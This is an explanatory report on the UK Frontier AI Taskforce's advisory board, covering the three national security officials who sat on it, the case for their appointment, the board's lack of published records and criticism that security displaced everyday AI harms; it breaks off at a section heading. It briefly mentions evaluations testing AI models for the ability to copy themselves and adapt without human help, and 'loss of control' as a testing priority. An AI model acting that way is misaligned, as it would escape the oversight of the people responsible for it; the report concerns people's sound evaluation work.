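# UK national security officials on the Frontier AI Taskforce advisory board

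## What was the Frontier AI Taskforce, and which security officials advised it?

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a team inside the British government that tested advanced artificial intelligence for dangers to the public. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The team was called the Frontier AI Taskforce for eight weeks, from 7 September to 2 November 2023, when it became the AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025). The technology investor Ian Hogarth chaired the taskforce, and seven people sat on its advisory board. Three of them were serving national security officials: Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ; and Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security.

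### From April to September 2023

The Frontier AI Taskforce began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had a wider purpose that included industrial ambitions as well as safety. The Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and his Technology Secretary promised it £100 million on 24 April 2023. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI systems that are trained on very large amounts of data and can be used for many different tasks. The government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, said the taskforce would help the country "build and adopt" the next generation of safe AI. The law firm Akin Gump, in *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023), read the plan as an attempt to develop British models that could rival ChatGPT, with possible uses in health care and education.

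The taskforce had funding before ministers appointed a chair. During their search, they took advice on the taskforce's design from Matt Clifford, Business Connect Magazine reported. Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds speculative research, and later joined the taskforce's advisory board.

Ministers announced Hogarth's appointment on 18 June. He had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018. The UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, gave safety research more prominence than before. It was to be a key focus in the months before an international AI safety summit that Britain would host that autumn. The government modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's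 Covid-19 vaccines, and promised Hogarth the same "agility and delegated authority". Because he had invested in AI, he agreed to steps that included selling personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

The new name, the advisory board and a first progress report were all made public on 7 September. In the report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its mission as building a research team "that can evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". An evaluation here is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. The taskforce wanted a neutral party to run these tests so that AI companies would not be "marking their own homework".

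The taskforce was still very small. When Hogarth arrived in June, the department that housed it employed one frontier AI researcher, who had three years of experience. Eleven weeks later, the team's researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience, though the taskforce did not say how many researchers it had. Yarin Gal, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, was to be research director, and Ollie Ilott came from the Prime Minister's private office to run the civil service side.

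In a written statement to the UK Parliament on 19 September, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), ministers said the taskforce's new name acknowledged its work on risk. They still expected it to pursue its earlier aims of strengthening British AI capability and finding uses for frontier models in public services.

### Its place in government

The taskforce was legally and financially an ordinary part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, was the accounting officer, the official who answers to Parliament for a department's spending. The taskforce's spending went into DSIT's annual accounts and came under the usual Treasury controls. DSIT ministers answered to Parliament for the taskforce's work.

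Hogarth, the chair, reported jointly to the Prime Minister and to the Technology Secretary, the minister in charge of DSIT. This gave him direct access to the head of the government, but the civil servant responsible for the money did not report to him.

The advisory board was not part of either line. Ministers told Parliament that its members would "guide and shape the Taskforce's work" and offer "expert insight", but did not mention any power over budget, staff or decisions.

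According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, in July 2026 the Prime Minister redistributed DSIT's functions among other departments and moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The same reorganisation created the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which is separate from the Frontier AI Taskforce.

### The seven advisers

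The Frontier AI Taskforce's progress report called the board an "Expert Advisory Board". Hogarth, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*, and ministers, in their statement to Parliament, called it the "external advisory board". Both names refer to the same members. "External" became the usual name, and the government still used it in November, when the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced that the board would go on to advise the institute.

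The taskforce introduced the seven members with these positions:

| Member | Position in September 2023 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor at the Université de Montréal; founder and scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute | AI research |
| Paul Christiano | Co-founder of the Alignment Research Centre; former head of language model alignment at OpenAI | AI safety research |
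| Matt Collins | Deputy National Security Adviser for Intelligence, Defence and Security | National security |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ | National security |
| Alex van Someren | Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security | National security |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | General practitioner; chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges | Medicine |
| Matt Clifford (vice-chair) | The Prime Minister's joint representative for the AI Safety Summit; chair of ARIA; co-founder of the investment company Entrepreneur First | Government and technology investment |

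Security officials were therefore the largest group, ahead of the two AI researchers. The taskforce said it included them because several risks from frontier AI "touch areas of national security". It called the seven its "initial" members and promised more names in due course. The ministerial statement twelve days later listed the same seven.

Clifford's job as vice-chair was to connect the taskforce with preparations for the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Neither the progress report nor the ministerial statement names the board's chair. It may well have been Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce, but that is a guess from his title.

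### Matt Collins and the National Security Secretariat

Collins worked in the National Security Secretariat, the Cabinet Office staff who coordinate security policy for the Prime Minister and the National Security Council, where senior ministers agree that policy. According to the College for National Security's *Guide to the UK National Security Community 2025* (2025), a handbook for officials, the Secretariat's staff prepare the Council's agendas and resolve disagreements between departments. They also lead the National Cyber Strategy, coordinate the response to major cyber incidents and ensure the country is prepared for chemical, biological and radiological threats.

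The National Security Adviser is the Prime Minister's principal adviser on national security and has two or three deputies. According to the Institute for Government's *National security adviser*, each deputy covers particular policy areas. Collins's areas, as given in his title, were intelligence, defence and security. Wikipedia's *National Security Adviser (United Kingdom)* lists him in the post from 2022. Little is public about his earlier career. The taskforce said he had spent 18 years in the civil service, in jobs covering national security, online harms and crime reduction. The government's announcement added only "IYKYK", internet shorthand for "if you know, you know".

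His responsibilities have grown since. Jonathan Powell, who later became National Security Adviser, is a special adviser, a political appointee who cannot perform certain official duties. Pat McFadden, then the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office, told Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy in *Oral evidence* (2025) that "Matt does all the things that a special adviser cannot do." Collins told the same hearing that he or another deputy chaired the National Security Council's committee of officials, but he corrected this a month later, writing that Powell chairs some of those meetings and a deputy acts as secretary. By March 2026 the UK government listed Collins as Executive Deputy National Security Adviser and head of the whole Secretariat. It listed nobody else under his 2023 title.

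### Anne Keast-Butler and GCHQ

Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) is the UK's signals intelligence, cyber and security agency. Its staff intercept, analyse and occasionally disrupt the communications of the country's adversaries. They work on terrorism, organised crime, hostile states and support for the armed forces. GCHQ also has a large defensive role, carried out mainly by its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which deals with nationally significant cyber attacks and advises the public and industry on how to protect themselves. The director is responsible for both intelligence and cyber defence, so Keast-Butler connected the board to the government's main body of cyber defence expertise as well as to its signals intelligence staff.

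Keast-Butler took over as director of GCHQ in May 2023, four months before the board's announcement, and was the first woman to lead the agency, according to Computer Weekly's *Anne Keast-Butler named as new director of GCHQ*. She had spent most of her career at MI5, the domestic security service, where she rose to deputy director general, in charge of all operational, investigative and protective security work. She had also spent two years on loan to GCHQ, running its work against terrorists and organised criminals, according to Merton College, Oxford's *Ms Anne Keast-Butler*. She also worked in Whitehall, where she helped start the National Cyber Security Programme. She still holds the GCHQ post, and Martin (2026) quoted her as director on 2 December 2026 in *GCHQ appoints Paul Chichester as first Tech Fellow*.

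### Alex van Someren and the scientific adviser's post

Most British departments have a chief scientific adviser, whose job is to bring evidence into decisions and challenge weak reasoning. According to the UK government's *Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security*, the adviser for national security gives independent scientific advice on security questions and works with the other advisers on problems that cross departments. A job advert for the post, which the recruitment site Jobijoba reposted, adds that the adviser leads on science and technology for MI5, GCHQ and the foreign intelligence service MI6, and oversees a programme to transform their technical work.

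Of the three officials, van Someren had the background closest to the industry the taskforce dealt with. His field is software engineering and computer science. He worked on the BBC Microcomputer at Acorn Computer in the 1980s, then co-founded several technology companies, two of which, ANT Software and nCipher, were listed on the London stock markets. Before entering government, he invested venture capital in early-stage "deep technology" companies. He was an adviser from July 2021 to March 2025, according to the UK government's *Alex van Someren*.

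Danielle George, a professor of radio frequency engineering at the University of Manchester, succeeded him on 1 April 2025 for a three-year term, according to techUK's *GCHQ appoints new Chief Scientific Advisor for National Security* (2025). She was still in post in 2026, when she gave a lecture at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. SoS-VO's *GCHQ Chief Scientific Adviser Highlights the Critical Role of Science in National Security* summarised the lecture.

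### How external were they?

The three officials worked more closely together than their titles suggest. According to the Institute for Government, the National Security Adviser at that time managed the heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, so Keast-Butler reported to the adviser Collins served as deputy. (Since Powell's appointment, the agency heads and the deputies have reported to the Cabinet Secretary, the country's top civil servant, as a newer guide from the institute explains.) The job advert lists the director of GCHQ as the scientific adviser's manager. If that was already so in 2023, van Someren sat on the board with his own manager. The evidence for this is weaker, because the advert survives as an undated repost and the government's website places the post under the Cabinet Office. But Keast-Butler confirmed George's appointment in 2025, which fits the advert.

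None of the three belonged to the taskforce or to DSIT. Collins was in the Cabinet Office, and GCHQ comes under the Foreign Secretary. They were "external" in the sense that they came from outside the team and its department, but they still worked in government, and nobody hid this. Hogarth described the members as experts "from academia, industry and government", and the press release, which North East Technology Park reposted as *Industry and national security heavyweights to power UK's Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), put their background in its headline. Clifford also held two public appointments, at ARIA and for the summit. According to the taskforce's own list, only Bengio, Christiano and Stokes-Lampard joined the external board without a government role.

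## Why were security officials appointed, and what is known of their work?

The government appointed security officials because it expected advanced AI to make cyber and biological attacks easier, and because some of what the government knows about such attacks is secret. Hogarth and ministers explained this reasoning several times in the autumn of 2023. The government has published almost nothing about what the officials did on the board.

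### The case for security advisers

The Frontier AI Taskforce wrote in its first progress report that AI models could, for example, increase the threat of cyber attacks as they approach human skill at writing software, and of biological attacks as they get better at modelling biology. It therefore wanted its advisory board to include both AI researchers and people whose job was to deal with such threats.

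Hogarth gave a fuller explanation on 12 September 2023, five days after the government announced the board, at a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. According to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he said that AI companies had been working out the national security implications of their products on their own, and that nobody had connected them with the experts in the British state who had "devoted their lives to protecting us from cyber and biological attacks". The taskforce had ten researchers with real experience of frontier AI by then, and Hogarth wanted to combine their knowledge with that of the security experts.

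He presented the board as part of this plan. He named Bengio and Christiano from research and Keast-Butler and Collins from security, and said he thought the four had never sat on an advisory board together. He did not mention van Someren.

Baroness Harding, a committee member, remarked that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth asked for patience, saying that he was 11 weeks into the job and more members would follow. He added that Stokes-Lampard, as a practising doctor, brought a view from outside AI and security. He said security came first because of "a sequencing challenge", as people in the field were already warning about cyber and biological risks and the consequences of ignoring them could be serious. He cited WannaCry, a ransomware attack that he said had caused £90 million of damage and disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts. He did not say that AI was involved,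 but used the attack to show that a new technology can make a new kind of attack possible, and that ordinary patients then suffer from what officials call a national security problem.

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge who gave evidence alongside Hogarth, wondered why the Ministry of Defence was not doing this work. He noted that the United States had a task force purely for defence, under its Deputy Secretary of Defense. Hogarth did not address the question. The board can be read as a middle course, in which the taskforce drew on security expertise from elsewhere but stayed in a civilian department, where it could also work on public services.

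### The argument from sensitive knowledge

On 26 October, Sunak (2023) made a stronger claim in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, saying that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. A week later, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the reason, which was that evaluations on national security issues "require access to very sensitive knowledge". The Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan (2023), added in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to the Lords committee, that such tests "could have legal ramifications for private actors", but she did not specify which laws she meant.

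Suppose a model writes a program that breaks into a common type of office network. A tester can run the program to confirm that it works, but to judge whether this matters, the tester must also know what attackers can do without the model. The model has added little if criminals already sell tools that do the same job, but it may let thousands of people do something that only a few governments could do before.

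GCHQ has some of the knowledge needed for that comparison from its intelligence and cyber defence work, and security companies and academics have other parts. Some of GCHQ's knowledge has to stay secret because publishing it would show hackers which of their methods GCHQ had noticed. The institute's plans included the same comparison. DSIT wanted to test whether AI systems could "meaningfully lower barriers" for a human attacker, which requires knowing how high those barriers already are.

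But ministers stated the claim too broadly. Private organisations were already testing models for dangerous abilities, and the taskforce was working with some of them. In September it announced partnerships with Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, and ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems for the ability to copy themselves and adapt without human help. By the end of October the taskforce had 11 partners, in fields that included biosecurity and cybersecurity. Outside testers can find out a good deal about what a model does, but they may lack the secret information to compare it with. A more defensible claim is that some national security evaluations need information that only governments have.

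That still does not explain why the head of GCHQ needed a seat on the board. Testers need access to the people in the agencies who understand attacks. An agency can provide that by lending staff, clearing researchers to read secret material or checking the design of a test, and none of this requires its director to join an advisory board. In November, DSIT promised that the new institute would draw on the expertise of "the defence and national security community", but it did not mention the board in that passage. The AI Security Institute now has people from that community on its own policy, operations and strategy staff.

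The members' expertise also only partly matched the risks. Biology was one of the two dangers in the progress report, but the taskforce did not describe any of the seven advisers as a biosecurity specialist. Keast-Butler and van Someren had expertise closer to computing. Collins probably had the closest connection to biosecurity, because the National Security Secretariat's work included biological threats.

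A more practical reason to choose senior people is that intelligence agencies are careful about whom they share secrets with, and a team of ten researchers, new to government, had little standing with them. Lawrence described a similar difficulty to the Communications and Digital Committee. He had chaired a group, on DSIT's behalf, to suggest projects for the taskforce, and it had produced no defence idea because ideas from that community were "very difficult to get hold of". An agency director who knows the taskforce's chair can tell her staff to help. Hogarth came close to this reasoning when he spoke of joining the two communities together, but the government does not appear to have explained publicly why it wanted such senior people.

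### What the board could and could not do

Ministers became slightly more specific about the board's role after their statement of 19 September. Nine days later, the minister Viscount Camrose (2023) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to a parliamentary question, that the board would "help to guide" the taskforce's safety research before the summit. BusinessCloud, closely following the government's press release, reported that members would share "evidence-based advice" in their own fields. The University of Birmingham, where Stokes-Lampard is a professor, expected members to "play an active role" in work on safety, public services and the effects of AI on society. All three descriptions date from the board's launch or soon after, so they show only what members were expected to do.

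Even as advisers, the three officials could suggest which attacks to test for, say whether a result was alarming, and introduce researchers to the right people in the agencies. Their appointment also signalled to other departments and to AI companies that the Prime Minister took the security risks seriously.

As board members, the security officials could not direct the taskforce's staff, who worked under Hogarth and Ilott, or stop a company from releasing a model. The institute that replaced the taskforce could not stop a release either. DSIT stated that the institute was not a regulator, would not designate any AI system as "safe" and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions".

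The officials had far more authority in their own jobs than on the board. Keast-Butler, for example, could assign GCHQ staff to help the taskforce. This makes the board's influence hard to trace. If GCHQ lent the taskforce an expert, an outsider could not tell whether it did so because Keast-Butler sat on the board.

### The record of meetings and advice

The government does not appear to have published the board's terms of reference, meeting dates, minutes or any account of its advice. No Freedom of Information release seems to provide this information either, although one may exist that is hard to find.

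A parliamentary question in October 2023 asked for the terms of reference of the taskforce and of the AI Council, an earlier group of advisers that the government had disbanded. In his reply, *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, the minister Scully (2023) explained how long Council members could serve but gave no terms of reference for the taskforce, which he still called by its old name seven weeks after the change. The question did not mention the advisory board, so he had no particular reason to describe it.

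Secrecy may partly explain the lack of published information about the board. In May 2024 Camrose (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that the institute would publish its findings where appropriate, after considering commercial, sensitive and national security information. He was referring to research findings, but the same concern could justify withholding minutes of a discussion with the director of GCHQ. It is a weaker reason for withholding a list of dates or a page on the board's purpose, and the Ministry of Defence publishes terms of reference and minutes for its AI ethics panel.

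A little more is known about how the government chose the members and handled conflicts of interest. DSIT told the press that it had picked them after a "robust due diligence" process (McGrath, 2023, *Turing Prize laureate and GCHQ boss join Sunak's AI taskforce*), but the article gives no details of the checks.

The department later published declarations for Hogarth and Clifford, of which Hogarth's is more detailed. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists his investments in four companies directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his shares in the first three and arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. The sale prices reflected the shares' value in June 2023, when he became chair, so that he would not profit from later events. He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies he had a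 financial interest in, and to keep non-public information from his outside businesses.

Clifford's entry is more useful as evidence about the board itself. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* dates his membership from 3 November 2023, the day after the institute replaced the taskforce, and lists it as still "ongoing" in February 2025. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) still listed him as vice-chair in January of that year, but it uses the institute's old name, so the entry may be out of date. Both documents suggest that the board continued to exist formally, but they don't show how often it met.

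It is unclear whether the three security officials made similar declarations. DSIT (2024) keeps registers for members of its boards and committees, but the three worked elsewhere in government and may have declared their interests there. The question matters most for van Someren, who had been a technology investor, though nothing public suggests that he had a conflict of interest.

Hogarth's own reports add little. The third (Hogarth, 2024, *AI Safety Institute*) came out in February and did not mention the board. It mentioned an "External Advisory Panel", but this was an international group working on a scientific report that Bengio chaired. In the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published that May, Hogarth thanked all the members of the advisory board "who have supported us over the past year" and named Bengio, Keast-Butler and Collins. He gave no example of their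 advice or of any change the institute made because of it. His thanks do not show whether the board met every month or its members only took an occasional phone call. The board had been public for only eight months, so "the past year" was either a loose phrase or a sign that some members had helped informally before September.

### The intelligence assessment of October 2023

There is better evidence that the security agencies contributed to the government's wider work on AI. On 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, the government published three papers on AI risks. One of them, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, drew on intelligence assessments as well as research, expert opinion and open sources.

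Official accounts differ slightly on who wrote the report. Sunak called its publication a "highly unusual step" and spoke of "an assessment by the UK intelligence communities", which implies that the agencies wrote it. The UK government's press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, described a report "drawing on sources including intelligence assessments", which could mean that other officials wrote it with material from the agencies. Hogarth later wrote that the government had included previously classified information in what it published before the summit.

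The assessment covered generative AI, meaning systems that create text, images and other content, and left out military uses. It expected that by 2025 the technology would do more to increase the speed and scale of existing threats than to create new ones. It judged digital threats such as cyber attacks and fraud to be the most likely to materialise and the most harmful. It rated full automation of computer hacking by 2025 as "unlikely", which on its probability scale meant a 25 to 35 per cent chance. It also judged that AI could help terrorists produce propaganda and plan attacks, but that the need for physical supplies would almost certainly remain an obstacle to sophisticated physical attacks.

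The paper judged it "highly likely", or 80 to 90 per cent probable, that governments would lack full insight into the progress of private AI companies, and that this would limit their ability to reduce the risks. The agencies therefore stood to gain from the taskforce too. Keast-Butler and Collins may have joined the board partly to learn from Bengio and Christiano, although neither official appears to have said so in public.

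The UK government did not say who wrote the assessment or which agencies were involved, and it did not name any member of the advisory board. GCHQ may well have contributed, but its analysts could have done so through ordinary government channels even if their director had not been on the board. The two AI researchers, Bengio and Christiano, were the only advisers with a documented part in the October papers. In the main discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, the government thanked eight expert reviewers, including Bengio and Christiano but not Collins, Keast-Butler or van Someren.

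## Did the board favour security risks over other harms, and was it open enough?

While the government was building up the taskforce in the summer of 2023, it closed two older groups of AI advisers. The first, the AI Council, closed in July. Since 2019 it had advised ministers on data ethics, skills, regulation, national security and defence. In *AI Council*, DSIT's closure notice, Donelan thanked the members, whose terms of up to three years were ending. DSIT said it was setting up "a wider group of expert advisers" on AI and other subjects.

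The second group was the board that advised the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a DSIT unit that helped public bodies and companies use data and AI responsibly. The board closed on 9 September, two days after the government announced the taskforce's board. There was no public announcement. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*, which broke the story later that month, reported that DSIT had updated the board's webpage in a way that sent no alert to subscribers. CDEI thanked the members on 26 September in a blog post, *Championing responsible innovation* (2023), which said their terms had "now ended". In the same post, Marion Oswald, a legal academic who had sat on the board, wrote of its "disbanding".

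Both descriptions are fair. Members served for two years, with an option to extend by one, under terms of reference published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2021). Their terms did run out, but ministers could have kept the board going and chose not to.

No published document shows that security advisers directly replaced ethics advisers, though the dates make it look that way. CDEI had already been losing political support for years. A former senior official there told The Record that ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing". By then the centre had worked under four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state. Its founders had expected it to become independent of government, but in 2023 it moved entirely inside DSIT.

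The taskforce did compete with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) for staff and attention, though. CDEI (2023) published minutes of its board's last meeting, on 5 September, at which staff described their work for the AI summit. Board members worried that the "AI Summit and Taskforce surge" would leave too few people for algorithmic transparency, the effort to make public bodies disclose which algorithms they use. They also told a visiting minister, John Whittingdale, that the summit's framing could be divisive.

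### The objections and DSIT's reply

Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge professor who gave evidence to the Lords alongside Hogarth, was also interim chair of CDEI's board. The Record asked him about Hogarth's concern with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with abilities beyond those of people. Lawrence called it "a misleading framing". He argued that even someone who accepts that AGI is possible still has to decide what to do now about regulation and governance.

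Lawrence was objecting to how the taskforce talked about AI, not to security work as such. He had told the Communications and Digital Committee that he was "very supportive" of the general approach and that security was "clearly a really live issue". He was more annoyed by what the publicity left out. The government was putting £30 million into a research hub on responsible AI at about the time it announced the summit, and hardly anyone noticed. Judging by the taskforce alone will therefore overstate how far the government neglected other harms.

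Another former member of CDEI's board told The Record anonymously that the taskforce was concentrating on generative AI and on distant security risks that it had "yet to really define", while CDEI worked on tools already in use. In Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board* (2023), a former member suggested that future "existential" risks are easy to focus on because they spare ministers the detail of what is happening now. To deal with current uses, officials have to look at how a particular tool affects particular decisions, and sometimes at the policy behind it.

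The complaint about undefined risks was reasonable in September 2023, when the taskforce had published little beyond a sentence each on cyber attacks and biology. It weakened in October, when the government's assessment of generative AI gave probabilities for specific threats. The motive the critics attributed to ministers is harder to assess, and their view of it warrants some caution because both had just lost their seats.

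The Record itself also objected that existing national authorities already covered cyber and biological threats. They did, but they could not judge a new model's abilities without people who knew how to test it. GCHQ was one of the authorities covering cyber attacks, and its director's seat on the taskforce's board made duplication less likely. The objection is stronger for biology, because the board had no biosecurity specialist.

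A DSIT spokesperson told both publications that CDEI's board had been appointed for a fixed term and that the department was now drawing on a broader group of experts "beyond a formal Board structure". Camrose gave Parliament much the same answer in October, as Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2023) shows. Neither he nor the spokesperson addressed the criticism of the taskforce's priorities or explained why a formal board no longer suited data ethics in the same week that DSIT announced one for frontier AI.

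### Two boards compared

CDEI's board had no more power than the taskforce's. It did not control the centre's budget or sign off its publications. But outsiders could find out much more about it.

| | CDEI's board, 2021–23 | The taskforce's board |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | By the Secretary of State, through the standard public appointments process | After "robust due diligence", with no details |
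| Length of term | Two years, with an optional third | Not public |
| Capacity | Personal and paid | Not public |
| Terms of reference | Public | No public copy known |
| Meetings | Public summaries | No public record known |
| Members' interests | Public register | Public declaration known only for Clifford |

Some of the difference is reasonable, because an open competition for the GCHQ director's seat would have made no sense if the government wanted her on the board. The government could have held one for the outside experts, although the taskforce was rushing to prepare for the November summit.

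Secrecy does not fully explain why the taskforce published no minutes of its board's meetings, since it could have used CDEI's format and left out anything classified. CDEI's minutes were short summaries that mostly attributed advice to "the Board" rather than to named people, and its terms of reference protected confidential information from partner organisations. Outsiders know that CDEI's advisers were uneasy about the summit because the centre published these minutes, though only in October, after its board had closed. They cannot tell whether Bengio or Stokes-Lampard raised a similar worry with Hogarth.

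The boards also drew on different kinds of experience. According to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the eight members of its board included Oswald, who chaired a police data ethics committee, and James Plunkett of Citizens Advice, a charity that helps people with problems such as debt and benefits. Eddie Copeland worked with London boroughs on technology, and Rumman Chowdhury ran Twitter's team on machine learning ethics. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the frontier AI company Anthropic, was also a member. None of the eight was a serving security official. On the taskforce's board, only Stokes-Lampard was there mainly to speak for people who encounter AI in daily life.

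### Who was missing

Baroness Harding told Hogarth at the Communications and Digital Committee that his team sounded like a "single-discipline" one. She had noticed that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and she compared the taskforce with the inquiry into human fertilisation, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, that led to Britain's 1990 law. Harding and several colleagues had just spent months on online safety, which meant protecting vulnerable people in everyday life, and she wanted to know who would do that for AI.

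Hogarth said he started with security risks because they were urgent, but he also gave a practical reason. He had learned from start-ups that people who try to do everything at once tend to get nothing done. This is a sensible defence for a team of ten with seven weeks until a summit, but a less convincing one for the board, because adding an ethicist to a list of part-time advisers would have taken little of the team's time. Hogarth had promised more members, but there is no sign that he filled this gap. In a May 2024 report on the AI Security Institute's website, he still described the board as made up of "National Security, technical and other specialists".

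Civil society groups focused their criticism on other members of the board. Two days before the summit, Byline Times published *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) by The Citizens, a non-profit that investigates data and democracy. The Citizens argued that the taskforce focused on frontier models at the expense of addressing harms that AI was already causing. But it was suspicious of the advisers with links to industry and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have funded much AI safety research. Clifford's company had taken money from two founders of the AI company DeepMind, Bengio's institute had received millions of dollars from Google, and Christiano had advised a large effective altruist funder. The article did not mention the three security officials.

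These connections are real, but they do not show that anyone gave slanted advice. The Citizens had a stronger point about openness. The taskforce had said that all appointments would follow DSIT's normal policy on conflicts of interest, but DSIT did not answer when The Citizens asked what this meant in practice.

### Did the security officials change the agenda?

Hogarth and ministers had apparently settled on the Frontier AI Taskforce's focus before its advisory board was made public. The taskforce announced its concern with cyber attacks and biological weapons in the same report that announced the appointments of the head of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser to the board. Two days earlier, staff had explained at CDEI's last board meeting that "safety", for the taskforce and the summit, meant long-term frontier risks. This order of events does not support the conclusion that the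 taskforce turned to the two dangers because the officials had joined its board.

The officials could still have influenced this focus earlier, since they must have agreed to join before 7 September and could have spoken to Hogarth during the summer. Security officials elsewhere in government could also have pressed for the same focus without sitting on the board. The appointments fit a decision that Hogarth and ministers had already made, and may have strengthened it by giving security officials a permanent place among the advisers.

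If the officials had pushed other harms aside, work on those harms should have shrunk after September. The taskforce's public plans went the other way:

- In September, the Frontier AI Taskforce brought in the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to develop "social evaluations" of frontier models.
- In October, the Frontier AI Taskforce recruited Chowdhury to work on evaluating social harms, less than two months after her seat on CDEI's board had disappeared.
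- In November, DSIT listed societal impacts among the new institute's four testing priorities, next to dual-use capabilities (those that could help criminals or attackers), the security of AI systems, and loss of control. The planned tests covered privacy, biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy, and would build on CDEI's work.

In November, DSIT also defined "AI safety" much more broadly than CDEI's staff had reported in September, covering physical, psychological, social and economic harms, whether deliberate or accidental. This is fairly good evidence that the security officials did not narrow the agenda. But it is only evidence of plans, and a list of four priorities does not show how the institute divided its money or researchers among them. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's later work still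 covered people's use of AI for political information and emotional support.

The critics have a stronger case about the kind of technology the new body examined. The institute was set up to study the most advanced AI, whereas CDEI's board had been concerned with ordinary tools that can treat people unfairly, such as software that predicts welfare fraud. Testing a chatbot for bias doesn't help someone whose benefits a council has stopped because of a crude statistical model. Work on such tools could lose priority without anyone on the taskforce's board opposing it, because it was outside the taskforce's main task from the start.

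The Lords committee similarly found in February 2024 that government policy had become too focused on "a narrow view of AI safety", as reported in SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). It still wanted ministers to tackle near-term security risks, together with societal ones, and to do more to promote the technology's benefits.

### The argument since then

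The government has since rebuilt part of what it closed. A new panel on responsible AI in the public sector first met in March 2026. The Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* lists its members, who include Lawrence as well as a trade union official, the founder of the parenting website Mumsnet and a former official of the National Cyber Security Centre. The page has a place for minutes of future meetings. But the panel is a pilot, and its chair, Jeni Tennison, wrote in the Government Digital Service's *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026) that it is "not a governance body" and cannot vouch for how public bodies use AI. Algorithmic transparency has also recovered, and the disclosure standard that CDEI's advisers had worried about now sets out what government departments must reveal about the algorithms they use.

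In 2023, critics complained mainly that security crowded out other subjects, but a new concern emerged when the UK AI Safety Institute changed its name in February 2025. The AI Now Institute, a US policy institute, warned in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) that using frontier AI for defence and national security carried significant risks of its own.

Rights groups still say that the government overlooks everyday harms. In November 2026 groups including Big Brother Watch, Privacy International and JUSTICE wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. In the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), they accused the government of a "continued failure" to regulate AI on the basis of human rights. The signatories said that AI systems had led to Black people being denied housing and welfare, and that officials were using other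 systems without proper scrutiny in decisions about refugees. They also complained that ministers had missed a 14 November deadline to answer a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. They asked for a law with binding duties on those who build and use AI, bans on some uses, and an independent regulator.

The signatories did not mention the 2023 taskforce, its board or the institute, so their letter is evidence that the dispute about priorities continues, but it is not evidence about the security officials. The government says much of the protection they want already exists. In 2026, a government witness told a parliamentary hearing on human rights that equality, data protection and human rights law applies to AI as to any other technology, and that the institute helps regulators understand the models.

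Burnham himself emphasised human control of AI that autumn. On 30 November he called on countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). Four days later, after a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch urged him in *Andy Burnham's Government Must Start Putting People Before AI Firms* (2026) to deal with the wider harms that AI was already causing people in Britain.

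## Which links to the security agencies lasted after the taskforce became an institute?

The advisory board continued after the taskforce became an institute, and the institute's website still described it in June 2026. There is no public information on whether Keast-Butler and Collins were members by then. There is better evidence of links through staff and shared work. A GCHQ official ran the institute for most of a year, and GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is working with it on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out complex tasks with little human supervision.

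### The board after November 2023

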